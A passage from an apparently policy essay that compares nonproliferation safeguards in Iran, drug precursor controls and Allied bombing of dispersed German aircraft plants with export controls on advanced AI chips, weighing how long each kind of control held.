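Kemp's sample includes only countries that started a centrifuge programme, so it leaves out any government that never started because the parts were too hard to get. This gap favours his critics, because his evidence is much stronger on what a determined state can do than on how many states the controls have discouraged.

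### Iran after the bombing

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States went beyond export controls and bombed Iran's enrichment plants. For the previous 23 years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, had routine access to Iran's declared sites and carried out hundreds of inspections a year, according to *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025). Shortly before the attack, they had verified more than 20,000 centrifuges at three plants.

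According to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (2)* (2025), the attackers also struck three sites that made centrifuges or their parts, in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan, in little over a week. The agency knew the Isfahan workshop well because it once had cameras there. The attackers would not have targeted workshops that nobody had declared or discovered.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that outsiders knew to be working, but they also ended the inspectors' counting. When the attacks began, the IAEA (2025) stopped all its field checks in Iran, for safety reasons and with Iran's agreement. Iran then passed a law that let its security council refuse inspections. According to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), by late February 2026 inspectors had returned at least once to nearly all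 the undamaged sites but to none of the bombed ones. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February and hit the Karaj workshop a second time.

Inspectors lost what they call "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where every item is. Without it, they have to reconstruct the whole inventory instead of checking only what has changed since their last visit, and the owner has had time to move things. The IAEA (2026) records that its board asked in November 2025 for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. But in June 2026 the agency could not report on the status of either, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026).

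The most recent IAEA report, from 13 November 2026, concerns an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not shown the agency the plant's design either, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

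The agency also cannot account for Iran's most dangerous material. In June 2025 the country had 440.9 kilograms of uranium close to weapons grade, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. Rauf calculates that the stockpile would fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long. Satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles moving around the entrance to the tunnels where Iran stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles were doing.

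Iran told the UN nuclear agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, which suggests that Washington now hopes to learn from informants what inspectors used to report to everyone. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle prevents inspections and that Iran is stonewalling.

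Small plants explain only part of this. Inspectors have also lost access to large bombed sites that are visible from orbit, because they could work in Iran only with its government's consent. But losing access matters more because centrifuge plants are small. If Iran depended on diffusion plants, satellites could probably show whether it was enriching uranium again. Because it uses centrifuges, an overseer who cannot enter the country has little evidence either way.

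### Cutting off the drug makers' chemicals

Methamphetamine can be made without a large plant or a state's resources, so police face many small laboratories that are hard to find. They have tried instead to control precursors, the chemicals that become part of the drug. In mid-1995 US authorities shut down a company that was supplying precursors to illegal producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the shutdown tripled the price of methamphetamine and cut its purity from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by half, and the share of arrested people who had used methamphetamine fell by 55 per cent.

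The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests took longer, but were close to their old levels within 18 months.

The effects of other controls have lasted much longer. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 measures against methamphetamine, cocaine and heroin. They judged 14 of the measures effective, with benefits that lasted from months to at least seven years. The table gives some of the largest effects in the review, with Dobkin and Nicosia's figures for 1995.

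| Control | Drug | Effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on wholesale chemicals, 1989 | Heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2 to 5 years |
| The same law | Cocaine | Price up 36%, purity down 4% | 1 to 2 years |
| Closure of a US supplier, 1995 | Methamphetamine | Price tripled, purity down from 90% to 20% | 4 months for price, about 18 for purity |
| US rule on a chemical for making cocaine, 2006 | Cocaine | Price doubled, use in the past year down 32% | Little recovery 5 to 8 years later |
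| Closure of a Mexican supplier, 2007 | Methamphetamine | US use in the past month down 45% | Still below its old level in 2014 |

The successful measures all cut off an essential ingredient, either by restricting its sale or by closing a company that was diverting it. The benefits lasted until producers found another ingredient or another seller. Giommoni and colleagues think methamphetamine usually recovers fastest because its makers can change their method, use different chemicals or move. Heroin and cocaine producers have fewer substitutes and cannot relocate as easily. The 2006 rule may have worked so well because it covered a substitute that producers had probably adopted after the 1989 law restricted their usual chemical. American production and exports of the substitute had surged just before the rule.

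Some of the 23 measures that failed covered chemicals that producers weren't using. For example, a 2005 American rule on certain mixtures had no effect on heroin because its makers used the pure chemical, although the rule may have kept them from turning to the mixtures as a fallback.

Many other drug controls targeted small producers. Limits on the sale of cold medicines in pharmacies stopped people from cooking methamphetamine at home, but the big producers never bought their ingredients in pharmacies. When Mississippi tightened its rules in 2005 and again in 2010, the number of laboratories that police seized fell by 63 per cent and then by at least another 50 per cent. The 2010 rules did not change the price, which suggests that the drug was as easy to buy as before. The number of closed sites can therefore be a poor measure of control if most of the supply comes from elsewhere.

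Elsewhere, producers got the chemicals or the finished drug from another country. One study in the review found that state laws in the United States more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine there, but increased imports from Mexico offset 62 to 83 per cent of the price rise that would otherwise have followed. When the Czech Republic tightened its rules, organised gangs bought the chemicals in neighbouring countries.

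These results come from a narrow set of 26 studies, of which 20 are American and 23 concern methamphetamine. In seven, another change at about the same time may explain part of the effect. None covers fentanyl, and the newest measure studied dates from 2010. Since then, producers have learned to start from chemicals one step further back, or to order new ones that suppliers design to fall outside the law. The lasting effects found for cocaine rest on only a few studies. Giommoni and colleagues suggest testing them in other countries, since all cocaine comes from South America and a real shortage should have appeared everywhere.

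### German aircraft factories under attack

In Germany, the government dispersed its own factories to keep them running, and enemy bomber crews were trying to stop production. The problem was otherwise the same, because the attackers had to find the sites before they could close them. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), which drew on postwar interviews with German managers and factory records to assess the bombing, describes how officials planned from February 1944 to split 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones. They reached about 300. Engine makers spread 51 plants over 249 sites between April and August 1944.

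German aircraft output kept rising. The Survey's summary volume, *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1945), gives 39,807 aircraft for 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before the main attacks. Dispersal did not cause the increase. Officials had planned the increase months earlier, and most factories had been working a single shift, so they had at least twice the capacity they were using. Bombs also damaged buildings much more than machine tools, which workers could often dig out of the rubble and restart.

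The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimates that Germany built about 18,000 fewer aircraft than it could have between July 1943 and December 1944, a shortfall of a quarter. About half of the shortfall came from bomb damage and half from dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. After dispersal, the industry needed about 20 per cent more indirect workers, such as drivers, inspectors and people who chased up missing parts. It ran short of experienced managers and toolmakers, and with so many sites it could hardly change a design. But the Survey thinks Germany would have lost at least as much production if the factories had stayed where they were.

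Allied intelligence on the German aircraft industry was fairly good in 1943, but once the industry dispersed, analysts lost track of many plants and put total production for 1944 at 22,440 aircraft, 44 per cent too low. The best hiding places were also the cheapest. Messerschmitt put up wooden workshops with green roofs under trees, and one of them took two months and 700,000 Reichsmarks to build. An underground plant cost nearly six times as much for less than half the working space and was still unfinished after ten months. The Allies never found the exact location of any forest factory, but they noticed that the Germans were using a nearby motorway as a runway, and Allied fighters destroyed many of the finished jets parked beside it.

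The system's weakness was transport. A factory that made a whole aircraft in one place needed only deliveries of materials, but the scattered plants also had to send wings, tails and engines to one another, often over hundreds of kilometres. When bombing broke up the railways and roads in late 1944, assembly plants that the Allies had never hit ran out of parts. Managers at one underground engine plant concluded that such a site could work only with its own power, water, forge, foundry and assembly line. Few sites came close to being that self-sufficient.

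Duplicate plants had helped while goods could still move. In May 1944 bombers destroyed the only plant that supplied the Focke-Wulf company with tail sections. A central committee could send Focke-Wulf identical sections from two other firms because they all built to the same master patterns. Such substitutions depended on a functioning headquarters, and central planning collapsed along with transport.

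The Survey concluded that the Allies should have aimed further upstream, at engine plants and at a few foundries that made special castings for jets. The attack on ball bearings gives a reason to doubt that judgement, which was made with hindsight. It suggests that a part that looks irreplaceable may not be, if its users have a stockpile and a few months to adapt. About half of Germany's bearings came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. After a raid in August 1943, output there fell to 35 per cent of its earlier level. The Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production, because factories had large stocks, engineers redesigned machines to use fewer bearings and other plants made more. The Allies also lost so many bombers that they stayed away for four months, which gave the Germans time to recover.

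Germany had no substitute for aviation fuel. Nearly all of it came from 13 synthetic oil plants, which were too large and complex to split into smaller sites. Their output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September. Up to 350,000 people worked on repairs, and the largest plant, Leuna, usually restarted within days or weeks of a raid, so the bombers had to return 22 times over a year to hold it to an average of 9 per cent of its capacity. Germany had more aircraft than ever but could not fly many of them. By January 1945 it had almost stopped building any except jets. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's summary attributes this to the lack of fuel, while the aircraft report puts more weight on transport.

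### How AI chips compare

The table sets these cases beside AI chips. It treats control as lasting for as long as producers could not get round it.

| Case | Suppliers of the controlled item | How easily producers could replace it | How long control held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | A few states at first, later many | Slowly, as ordinary industry improved | About 20 years, by Kemp's account |
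| Methamphetamine ingredients | A few large illegal sources, many possible ones | Easily | Usually 4 months to 2 years |
| Heroin and cocaine chemicals | Many legal makers | With difficulty | 1 year to more than 7 |
| German ball bearings | Half from one town | Fairly easily, with stocks and redesign | No measurable effect on war production |
| German aviation fuel | 13 main plants | Hardly at all | Until the end of the war, with constant attacks |
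| Advanced AI chips | One main maker, one source of key machines | With great difficulty | Four years so far, with smuggling |

AI chips are most like German aviation fuel in their number of suppliers, because a few huge plants make them and nobody has managed to make them in small ones. Germany could scatter its factories but not its fuel plants, and it ran short within months because aircraft burned fuel on every flight. Chips, by contrast, keep working for years after supplies stop. Data centres use up electricity from day to day, but their owners can generate it on site. Overseers can still cut off new chips, because an AI developer can't scatter the fabs, but this works more slowly than cutting off power would.

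Scattered AI sites also depend less on the links between them than German aircraft factories did. An assembly plant with no engines had to stop, but a site that uses one of the newer training methods can keep working for a while after losing its connection to the others.

The drug cases show that controls can take effect quickly when producers need fresh supplies for every batch, but can also fail quickly. Chip controls take effect and fail more slowly. By the earlier estimates, a government that started building a fab on the day of the cut-off might reach mass production when about half of its existing AI processors had failed. That assumes TSMC's speed and access to the best machines. China has neither, and three years after the American controls began it was still making far fewer AI chips than the United States.

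Chips, like methamphetamine ingredients, leak through countries with weaker rules. The pharmacy laws inconvenienced ordinary customers and closed home laboratories but did not affect the large producers. Extending chip controls to consumer graphics cards would probably have a similar effect, hampering hobbyists far more than a state or a company with other ways to get chips.

AI computing resembles enrichment in the heat it produces. A hall with one eight-chip server on every square metre of floor would draw about 10,200 watts per square metre, almost the same as a diffusion plant. Spacing the servers out to one per 64 square metres would bring that down to the level of a centrifuge plant. AI operators could therefore hide their heat by using more floor space, without the new machine that enrichment required, although training across widely spaced servers would be less efficient.

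Kemp's explanation of why export controls on centrifuges failed applies only partly to chips. The centrifuge a state needs for a bomb has not changed since the 1960s, so ordinary industry had time to catch up. The best chips keep improving, so a government can keep a rival behind by withholding the newest ones. But chip controls have the same weakness as centrifuge controls when the goal is to block a fixed AI ability, such as helping somebody design a weapon. They may fail much sooner, because such an ability needs less computing every year.

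Bombing Iran's enrichment plants moved the problem of control from the plants to the uranium they had already enriched. A finished AI model is even harder to control, because even a very large one fits on a portable drive and, unlike uranium, can be copied. Attacking the data centres after training would leave copies stored elsewhere intact, though it would limit how many the owner could run at once.
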